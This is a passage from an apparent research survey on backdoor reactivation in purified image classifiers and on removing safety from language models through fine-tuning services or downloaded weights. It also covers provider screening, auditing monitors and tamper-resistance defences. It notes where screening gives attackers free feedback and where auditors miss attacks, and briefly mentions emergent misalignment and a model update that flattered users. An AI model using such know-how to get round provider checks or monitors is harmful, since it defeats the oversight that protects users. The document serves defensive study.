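Transfer worked surprisingly well, with average success rates ranging from 70% against FST to over 99% against NC and NAD. The figures for FT-SAM are probably unreliable, since all seven are identical to the white-box figures for I-BAU, which looks like a copying error. Transfer also raised the ASR on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. After a defence called CleanCLIP, the original triggers worked 27% of the time and the altered ones 70%.

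### Revived backdoor or adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to such inputs even without a backdoor. The search for Δ is a standard way of making adversarial examples, except that it starts from pictures that already contain a trigger. A high success rate on a purified network may therefore have little to do with the old backdoor.

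To check, Zhu, Liang and Wu ran the same attack on clean networks:

| Network and dataset | White-box: clean | White-box: defended | Query-only: clean | Query-only: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

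They conclude that defended networks are significantly more vulnerable than clean ones. This is clearly true on Tiny ImageNet. But for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the setting of their main results, the query-only attack succeeded only three percentage points more often on defended networks than on clean ones. The difference falls to 1.5 points if we exclude NC and NAD, which often failed to remove the backdoor. Compared with a clean network, the attack succeeded 14 points less often on networks repaired by SAU and 18 points more often on those repaired by FT-SAM.

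The number of classes may explain some of this. CIFAR-10 has ten, so pushing a picture into a particular class is fairly easy even without a backdoor. Tiny ImageNet has 200, so a leftover backdoor could make more of a difference there. But GTSRB, a collection of German road signs, has 43 classes and a query-only difference of just 11 points, so the number of classes can't be the full explanation.

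Zhu, Liang and Wu's conference slides also compare the original trigger, the altered trigger and a general perturbation that does not use the trigger. Inside the network, the altered trigger had much the same effect as the original, while the general perturbation had a different effect. Starting the search from the original trigger was also faster, and both triggers were more robust to random noise than the general perturbation.

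This is evidence for a leftover backdoor, though some of the similarity is unsurprising because the altered trigger is mostly the original trigger. The faster search is stronger evidence, because starting from the original trigger should help little or not at all if the backdoor were completely gone. Running both searches on a clean network would test that assumption.

If an altered trigger works equally well on clean networks, even perfect purification would not stop it, and the operator needs a network that resists adversarial examples in general. Whether the attack relies on the backdoor also affects who the likely attacker is, since anyone can search for adversarial examples but only someone who knows the trigger can start the search from it.

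### Copying a retuned network

Min and colleagues built their query-based reactivation attack on retuning. They retuned a purified network until its backdoor returned, then looked for changes to the input that would make the purified network, with its weights untouched, behave like the retuned one. A small generator network φ produces a separate change for each picture x. They train it to minimise

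E[ S( l(W_ra; x), l(W_p; x + ε·φ(x)) ) + α·L( f(W_e; x + ε·φ(x)), y ) ]

W_p stands for the purified network, W_ra for the retuned copy and W_e for a network from exact purification, where the defender knows the real trigger. S measures the difference between two sets of class scores, written l. The first term pulls the purified network's scores towards those of the retuned copy. The second pushes the exactly purified network's output towards the correct label y, and α sets the weight of this term. The limit ε lets each pixel change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels.

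Min and colleagues added the second term because their first version also fooled clean networks, and they suspected it was producing ordinary adversarial examples. They would have preferred a clean network for this term, but an attacker may not have one, so they used the exactly purified network instead. With both terms, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose by an average of 66.13 points across five purification methods. The changes had little effect on clean networks or on pictures without the trigger.

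They see this selectivity as evidence that the generator has found the backdoor itself, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the generator is trained to be selective in this way. Half of its 1,000 training pictures are clean, and the retuned copy mostly classifies those correctly, so the generator learns to leave them alone. The second term trains it not to fool a network that closely resembles a clean one. Some adversarial examples fool one network but not another, and training with this objective could find them even if no backdoor remained.

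A stricter control would replace W_p with a clean network and change nothing else. If the generator could make the clean network copy the retuned one just as well, the result would provide little evidence about leftover backdoors.

Min and colleagues also tested other poisoning rates and larger networks, but left out defences for which retuning had produced only a low ASR. This is understandable, since the generator needs a working backdoor to copy, but the additional results therefore cover only cases where the attack had a good chance of succeeding.

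### Are queries enough?

Min and colleagues say that the attack reactivates backdoors "solely through querying". This is true of the last step, when the attacker sends the altered picture to the model, but the preparation requires much more than querying.

The attacker needs the purified network's weights to train it further into the retuned copy. Training the generator in the usual way also requires the weights, because it involves calculating gradients through the purified network. An attacker could try to estimate those gradients from many queries, but Min and colleagues describe no method for doing so. The exactly purified network is easier to get, because the attacker knows the trigger and may have kept the backdoored network.

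So the attacker needs a private copy of the purified model that they can train, but does not have to change the copy the victim runs. This is realistic if the defender publishes the purified model, and much less realistic if the model is available only through an interface. Zhu, Wei and colleagues still adopt the attack for an adversary who can only query the model, and repeat the claim that queries alone are enough to produce the perturbations.

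The transfer experiment is a better guide to what an attacker without the purified weights could do. Min and colleagues trained the generator against one purification method and tested its output on networks purified with the other methods. The average ASR was 32.1%, which is the success rate itself, whereas the 66 points measured a rise. An attacker could prepare this attack using only their own copy of the backdoored network. Someone who had only poisoned a public dataset would first have to train such a network, and would probably do worse because the victim's network would come from a different training run.

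The query-only attack by Zhu, Liang and Wu works without access to the model's weights, but it needs the model to return a score for every class. A service that returned only the top label or limited the number of queries would make the attack harder. Both attacks change pixels across the whole picture, so the attacker must control the image file. That is possible when uploading a photograph to an identity check, but not when sticking a Post-it note on a stop sign.

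### Other patterns that work

A reactivating input need not resemble the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for visibly different patterns with the same effect. They averaged a network's internal activity over clean pictures and over pictures with the trigger, and took the difference as the "backdoor direction" d. They then altered clean pictures to maximise

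J(x) = −L(f(x), t) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

Here φ(x) is the network's internal representation of the picture, and β sets how strongly the search is weighted towards the backdoor direction. After defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, these alternative triggers still worked more than 90% of the time. The search uses gradients, so it needs the defended network's weights.

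An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the target class did about as well. Abad and colleagues found that its perturbations could also point along d, and they take this as a sign that both searches exploit the backdoor. But they define the "backdoor region" as all internal representations that the network assigns to the target class. Any successful adversarial example aimed at that class lands there, including one made for a clean network. Some alignment with d is also to be expected, since moving along d raises the target class's score.

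A more direct test would be to remove the direction and see which attack inputs stop working. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) show that this kind of intervention is possible. They found a trigger direction in a common type of image model and changed the backdoor's behaviour by manipulating that direction in the activations and in the weights. If removing the direction from a purified model disabled altered triggers but not ordinary adversarial examples, that would be good reason to say the altered triggers revive the backdoor.

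### Defences against altered inputs

An operator could add random noise to every incoming picture to disrupt the attacker's search. Zhu, Liang and Wu list this among the limitations of their attack, but their results suggest it is a poor defence. At the strongest noise level they tried, accuracy on clean pictures was only 67–70%, and the attack still succeeded 57–75% of the time.

Training on adversarially altered pictures seems to help more, which would explain why SAU did best against the query-only attack. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports a separate test on GTSRB in which the attacker had unlimited queries and saw full class scores. SAU again kept somewhat more altered pictures out of the attacker's chosen class than FT-SAM or a new pruning method called IMS, but the network recognised the altered pictures correctly about as often with all three defences.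 IMS kept the ASR below 50% in half of the cases.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues go further in this direction with BI-BAU, which generates pictures that would set off the old backdoor but keep their original content, and trains the network to label them correctly. On CIFAR-10, the version that does not need to know the target class reduced the average ASR over eight attacks from 99.6% to 1.4% and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. They report that the ASR stays low under both retuning and the attack by Min and colleagues.

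They also point out a weakness in PAM, which relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger. BTI-DBF struggles when the trigger is hard to separate from a picture's normal features. On one such attack, SIG, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 83% after BTI-DBF was applied. BI-BAU avoids this problem by generating new altered pictures throughout training instead of relying on a trigger reconstructed beforehand. This is also a form of adversarial training, so BI-BAU's resistance to altered inputs may come partly from making the network harder to fool in general.

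## Training through a provider's fine-tuning service

Customers of a fine-tuning service can have the model's weights changed, so they do not need an existing backdoor. An attacker who can only send inputs is limited to what a defence has left in the model. The usual attack through a fine-tuning service is harmful fine-tuning, and the attacker has to get the whole job past a provider who can inspect or alter it at every stage.

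### From upload to use

Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Suppose an insurance company wants a model that writes claim letters in its house style. The company uploads a file of example requests, each with the letter the model should write.

Before training starts, Microsoft automatically screens the file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If any of these exceeds a set severity, the job fails and Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure. Otherwise, Microsoft trains the copy, then holds simulated conversations with it to measure how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If it does so too often, the customer cannot deploy it, and Microsoft again lists the categories and asks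 the customer to review the data and resubmit. Microsoft does not charge for a job that fails either check.

Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have configured their own content filters elsewhere. The evaluation runs in a private workspace and saves only whether the model is deployable.

These rules suit the insurer, which can easily correct a file and does not want Microsoft to keep its customers' claims. They also help an attacker by giving free feedback on each failed attempt. Microsoft could use the stored verdicts to notice a customer who fails repeatedly, but it lists no limit on attempts.

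The four categories cover kinds of offensive or upsetting content. A provider would need a separate test to find out whether the copy still refuses dangerous requests in general.

Providers can keep checking the fine-tuned copy while it is in use. Microsoft screens prompts and outputs in real time for hosted models with content filtering switched on, so a filter may block an answer that the copy no longer refuses to give. Providers can also trace misuse to a person. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, since November 2026 companies that resell access to Gemini have been able to attach an anonymised label for each end user, which lets Google act against one abuser without suspending the whole project.

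The customer and the provider divide control roughly as follows:

| Stage | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Chooses the training examples | Screens them and can reject the file |
| Training | Sets a few options | Chooses the training method and runs it |
| Evaluation | Receives the verdict | Chooses the tests and the thresholds |
| Use | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Keeps the weights, filters traffic and can withdraw the copy |

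The options differ between services. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists options including the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

A provider that screens uploads for harmful answers has little to check in reinforcement fine-tuning, because the upload need not contain any example answers. The customer uploads prompts and a reward function, which is a rule for scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the function scores each one between −1 and 1, and the service adjusts the adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google Cloud recommends dozens to a few hundred prompts and lets customers combine up to 16 reward functions, including ones they have programmed themselves. To screen for harmful answers, the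 provider would have to look at which answers earn a reward during training.

### What customers can train in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which features in much of the research on this attack. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

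Existing fine-tuned copies will work until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has set the retirement date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions as 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains a copy at the last opportunity will have about a week to use it.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer customers need fine-tuning, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

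Customers can still fine-tune some of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. Microsoft advertised itself as the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026, and guaranteed training until the end of September. It allows training on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini until those base models are retired. Reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 left preview in May 2026, but Microsoft offers it only to customers it has approved (Microsoft, 2026).

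Google is expanding its service. It made ordinary fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. It also offers reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. The release notes up to 23 November list no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model.

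Customers have been able to fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. The model offered, Claude 3 Haiku, was Anthropic's most compact at the time. In May 2026, Sawers still listed Claude on Bedrock among the available services. Amazon also lets customers train its own Nova models, and in February 2026 it extended reinforcement fine-tuning to open-weight models including GPT-OSS and Qwen (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026).

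Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, trains open-weight models on the company's computers, but customers write much of the training procedure themselves and can download the result. The company can refuse a job or inspect it while it runs. Once a customer has downloaded the model, the company has no more control over it than the publisher of any other open-weight model has over theirs.

Most of the closed models that a new customer can train are therefore small or more than a year old. An attacker gains less from training these, since someone who just wants a model without refusals can download an open-weight one and train it without any checks. Attacking a service makes sense if its tunable models are better than any that can be downloaded, or if the attacker lacks the hardware or skill to train a model alone.

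### How far attackers have got

In October 2023, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They trained the model on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The share of harmful test instructions for which the model's answer received the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

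That result is now dated, because OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the copies customers had trained from it, and providers have tightened their screening since 2023. But attackers have adapted. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues produced a copy of GPT-4 that followed harmful instructions 99% of the time and got past dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output filters. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from the strongest models OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then allowed customers to tune.

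Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges training examples and answers one at a time has a fundamental limit, because every item can be harmless by itself. They also built an improved monitor, which caught earlier attacks but missed their own.

This can happen without any attack. In the insurer's file, each letter might be polite and correct, but every letter to one district might be a rejection. Nobody reading a single letter would notice the pattern, but a model trained on the file could learn to reject claims from that district.

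The limit applies to checks on single items, so checks on a whole dataset or on the finished copy might still work. The demonstration was also fairly narrow, since it obtained answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, which are less useful to a criminal than detailed instructions.

### Losing safety by accident

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also trained models on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them the same harmful test instructions:

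| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 33.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 18.8% |

One likely reason is that both collections consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so the model gets far more practice at complying than at refusing. In the same experiments, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples processed before each adjustment to the model) also generally did more damage, so a provider could prevent some of it by limiting the settings customers may choose.

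Some harmless examples do much more damage than others. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared small selections from ordinary datasets. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with fewer than 20% of harmful requests after training on 100 random examples, but with more than 70% after training on the 100 they had predicted would do the most damage.

Fine-tuning can also change much more than refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A company could plausibly cause something similar by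 training on its own badly written software.

A failed evaluation is therefore hard to interpret, because a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests may belong to an attacker or to the insurer. Microsoft's advice to review the data will not help the insurer if nothing in the data is wrong.

Customers can do a little to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends leaving the safety instructions out of the training prompts and adding them when the model is in use. In the paper's tests, this preserved considerably more of the original safety than including the same instructions at both stages. The method is free, but it works only for customers who want their model to be safe.

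### Constraints during training

Since the provider runs the training, it can change how the copy learns, whatever the customer's intentions. The simplest change is to mix examples of refusals into the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that a few hundred such examples, about 3% of the training set, made a model substantially safer. Adding too many made the model refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, which would make the service less useful to ordinary customers.

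*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two kinds of data. Training alternates between a phase on refusals and a phase on the customer's examples. Huang and colleagues found that alternation alone worked badly when the refusal phases were short, because the weights drifted too far in between. They therefore added a penalty to each phase,

(ρ/2)·‖W − W_prev‖²

where W_prev is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase. A larger ρ keeps the copy closer to its last position. The provider pays for the extra training on refusals, and too large a ρ would stop the customer's copy from learning its task.

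*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) presents a more selective constraint. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins, and that harmful fine-tuning changes these same tokens most. Their method therefore restrains the opening of each answer and leaves the rest almost free. For the token in position t, the training loss is

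−(2/β_t)·log σ( β_t·log r_t )

r_t is the probability the copy assigns to the customer's token, divided by the probability the original model assigns to it. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β_t sets the strength of the constraint.

Differentiating the loss shows what it does. The update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by

w_t = 2 / (1 + r_t^β_t)

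At the start of training r_t is 1, so the weight w_t is also 1 and the copy learns at the normal rate. As the copy moves away from the original, w_t falls, and it falls faster when β_t is large. Qi, Panda and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 after that. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as in the original. If it is the third token, its weight is 2/(1 + 10²), or about 0.02, and learning on that token has nearly stopped. If it is the fiftieth, its weight is still about 0.89.

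They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful answers, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Harmful examples with a trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The last three rows show how much performance honest customers would lose on ordinary tasks. The score for summaries fell from 51.7 to 50.1 and accuracy on database queries from 99.1% to 98.5%, which few customers would notice. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. A customer who had paid for fine-tuning to improve a model's mathematics might well object, particularly as ordinary fine-tuning on that data had done little harm.

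Attackers can also plan around the constraint because it is fixed. *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan et al., 2025) describes attacks that get past defences concentrated on the start of an answer. A provider might respond by constraining more of each answer, but each additional constrained token further limits what the customer can teach the model.

A different design uses a backdoor as the defence. In *BackdoorAlign* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the provider writes a secret prompt, places it in front of a few examples of refusals and adds these to the customer's file. The copy learns to refuse harmful requests whenever the secret prompt is present, and the provider then inserts the prompt before everything the customer sends. As few as 11 such examples made maliciously tuned models about as safe as the originals, without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The method depends on the provider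 controlling the copy and keeping the prompt secret, because a customer who could download the copy could run it without the prompt, and one who discovered the prompt could try to train against it.

Providers can also intervene on the model's internal activity. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) identified directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They pushed the activity along the unwanted direction during fine-tuning, then removed the push when training was over. Because the push already supplied the trait, fitting the data required less change to the weights in that direction. This limited the unwanted change while largely preserving general ability. However, the provider has to know in advance which traits to guard against, and a customer could be teaching the model something for which the provider has no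 direction.

### Repair after training

A provider can instead let the training run normally and correct the copy before releasing it. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of the original model, one from before safety tuning and one from after. In each layer it computes

V = W_safe − W_base

C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

V is the change that safety tuning made to that layer, and multiplying another change by C approximately projects it onto the directions of V. Let ΔW be the change that the customer's adapter makes to the layer. If ΔW and C·ΔW point in similar directions, the provider keeps ΔW. If their similarity is below a threshold, the provider replaces ΔW with C·ΔW, which discards most of the part of ΔW that lies outside the directions of V.

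This method needs no additional data or training. Hsu and colleagues report that models trained on purely malicious data were about as safe as the originals, and that models trained on a mixture of malicious and benign data kept most of their ability at the customer's task. A stricter threshold overwrites more layers, which removes more of what honest customers wanted from the training.

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) describes an even simpler repair, which adds the safety change back to the whole model:

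W_repaired = W_tuned + γ·(W_safe − W_base)

Here γ sets how much to add. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to models that had lost some of their safety through training on ordinary tasks in several languages, and in programming and mathematics. The rate of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models trained with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models in which training had changed all the weights.

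OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour in models like those Betley and colleagues had produced. This suggests that accidental damage can often be reversed with little training, though a provider first has to notice it.

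The experiments on purified image classifiers raise the possibility that such repairs are shallow, and a little more training might well undo them. This matters less in a fine-tuning service, because the customer can change the weights only by submitting another job, and the provider can repeat the repair after each one. A shallow repair may therefore be good enough as long as the provider keeps the weights. For a model that anyone can download, protection has to be in place before release and survive whatever training follows.

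Google's continuous tuning lets a customer start a new job from an already tuned copy. If a provider limits how much each job can change the model, but measures the change from the previous copy, a customer could make a large total change over many small jobs. Measuring every job against the original model would close this gap, but would also make long series of legitimate improvements harder.

### Judging the whole job

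The conclusion of Davies and colleagues suggests checking the dataset and the finished copy together. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested such a check in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. Their auditor is a language model that can examine the training data, question the original and fine-tuned models, and compare their answers. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. They ran more than 1,400 audits on eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuned models. All the attacks got past simple content moderation of the dataset.

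With the best set of tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs. It caught some attacks that had evaded both moderation and ordinary safety evaluations. It had more trouble with harmless jobs that had accidentally weakened a model's safety slightly. The correct verdict is also hardest to define in these cases.

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, most of the auditor's alarms would be false if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs and one in a thousand is malicious. The auditor would catch about 56 of the 100 attacks and flag 999 honest jobs, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. A provider could not reasonably ban customers on that basis. It could have a person review flagged jobs, or apply one of the stronger constraints only to those jobs, which would spare most customers the loss of performance. The true false-positive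 rate could be higher, because five harmless models are a small sample of what real customers train.

Persona vectors offer a check that a provider can run before training begins. For each of the n prompts xᵢ in the customer's file, it compares the customer's answer yᵢ with the answer ŷᵢ that the model would have given by itself:

ΔP = (1/n)·Σ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ]·v

Here a is the model's average internal activity over an answer, and v is the direction of an unwanted trait. A large ΔP means the file as a whole pulls the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues found that ΔP predicted how much a trait would change during fine-tuning, and that it identified problems someone reading the individual examples might miss. The provider has to generate an answer to every prompt in the file, which takes considerable compute for a large job. The measure can also miss harm that doesn't lie along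 any known direction.

Neither check can establish who is responsible. A customer whose file fails may have written the harmful examples or may have collected them without knowing that an outsider had planted them. Microsoft avoids part of this difficulty with its approval process for GPT-5, which requires it to examine customers before they submit a job. Approval also makes it harder to open a new account after a ban and gives the provider someone to hold responsible if a fine-tuned copy causes harm. But large, established companies are best able to get through such a process, so a small firm with an honest purpose may have to use an older model or train an open-weight one.

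## Training a downloaded open-weight model

A firm that cannot get approval to use a fine-tuning service can download an open-weight model and train it on its own computers. An attacker can do the same, and no provider screens the training data, tests the trained model or filters its answers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes other controls a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Filters that check prompts and answers are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model can leave them out. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies, and cannot take a bad model back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b,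 which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

The attacker also has the advantage of acting after the developer. The developer can test a defence before release but then has to commit to it, while the attacker can study the released weights and train for as long as they like. The attacker has no use for a backdoor planted earlier, since they only want to remove the refusals and keep the model's abilities. Removing refusals is cheap when the model has only ordinary safety tuning. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an early demonstration in which researchers undid the safety tuning of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

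Researchers have therefore tried to build tamper resistance into the weights, so that the safeguards survive later changes.

### Blocking the attack or making it backfire

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compared fifteen such defences. A useful attack has to produce a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Anchoring defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction defences let it learn them, but are meant to make the same training ruin its general ability.

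All fifteen build on the ordinary objective of safety tuning,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_s is the loss on refusing harmful prompts and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. The attacker's aim is to reduce a different quantity, L_h, the loss on harmful answers. Zloczower and colleagues found that the defences add to the basic objective in four ways, which they call templates.

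One template trains the model to keep refusing when something disturbs it. The developer minimises

max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ·L_c(θ)

The defensive training prepares the model for the worst disturbance in Δ, a set of small disturbances. In Vaccine, an anchoring defence, these are changes to the model's internal activations. The defence protects only against disturbances up to a limited size, and an attacker who keeps training the model can exceed that limit.

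RepNoise, also an anchoring defence, instead tries to remove the information that harmful answers depend on. Its template is

L_align(θ) − β·L_h(θ) + α·R_purge(θ; D_h)

The second term raises the loss on harmful answers. R_purge pushes the model's activations on a set of harmful examples, D_h, towards random noise, so the attacker's training has less to build on. However, it can only scramble representations the model already has, and later training may build new ones.

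Other defences rehearse the attack:

L_align(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

Here θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R penalises whatever the developer does not want to find there. Booster simulates one training step on harmful examples and penalises the resulting fall in L_h. If g is the gradient of L_h and η the length of the step, that fall is approximately

L_h(θ) − L_h(θ − η·g/‖g‖) ≈ η·‖g‖

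Booster therefore makes L_h nearly flat around the released weights, so the attacker's first steps achieve little, but L_h may be steep a little further away. TAR simulates an attack of many steps. CTRAP also simulates an attack, but it trains the model to self-destruct afterwards by printing a meaningless error token in ordinary conversation.

The last template links harmful learning directly to a loss of ability, without simulating an attack:

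L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

SEAM's coupling term is the cosine similarity between g_h, the gradient on harmful examples, and g_c, the gradient on a set of ordinary examples, D_c. A small step of size η against g_h changes the ordinary loss by about −η·(g_h·g_c). SEAM trains the two gradients to point in opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative, so the ordinary loss rises as the harmful loss falls. This also holds only near the released weights, because both gradients change as training changes the weights.

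Zloczower and colleagues conclude that every template protects against a limited attacker, and that nothing enforces the protection after release. They predict that a defence that works early in an attack will weaken as the attack continues.

### Training for longer

To test this, they applied six defences to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr. The defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, VAA, SAM-unlearning and SDD. VAA concentrates on the safety examples a model forgets most easily, SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers under small changes to its weights, and SDD trains it to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text. None of the six uses the RepNoise template.

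The attack was ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful prompts and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, for three epochs (3,375 steps of eight examples each). Zloczower and colleagues repeated it at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, and also attacked the undefended originals. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request. They measured capability as accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

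In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. These runs, all at the highest learning rate, show how much the outcome varied:

| Model | Defence | Harmfulness | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451, then 0.537 |
| Zephyr | CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574, then 0.501 |
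| Qwen3 | VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455, then 0.255 |
| Zephyr | VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425, then 0.378 |

Vaccine did worst here, since the attack made the model both more harmful and more capable. VAA arguably succeeded on Qwen3, because the attacked model did about as well as random guessing. VAA also kept Zephyr's harmfulness low at every learning rate, but the defence had removed much of the model's capability (0.664 when undefended) before anyone attacked it.

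The result of 72 out of 72 is weaker than it sounds, because a rise of 0.022 counts as a failure even though a developer might be quite happy with it. The runs are also closely related, as each combination of model and defence appears three times with the same random seed. The comparison with the undefended models is more informative. The defences made practically no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

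The results also suggest that many of the defences fail without an especially long attack. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, as it did in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues say the defences delay the attack, but the delay often seems to have been short.

The attack was deliberately simple and varied only in length and learning rate. A real attacker could also change the data or the training method, which might restore some of the capability lost in runs like VAA on Qwen3. The one clear defensive success, VAA on Zephyr, might also fail against a longer or better attack.

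### Choosing the strongest attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) looked for the strongest attack on each model. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences added by other researchers. Most of the attacks trained the model on harmful examples in various forms, two used harmless data to imitate accidental damage, and one altered the model's internal activations without changing its weights.

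For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues then took the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. They needed this limit because careless training can severely damage a model. When the search maximised the measured harmfulness of Qwen3-8B's answers without the limit, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

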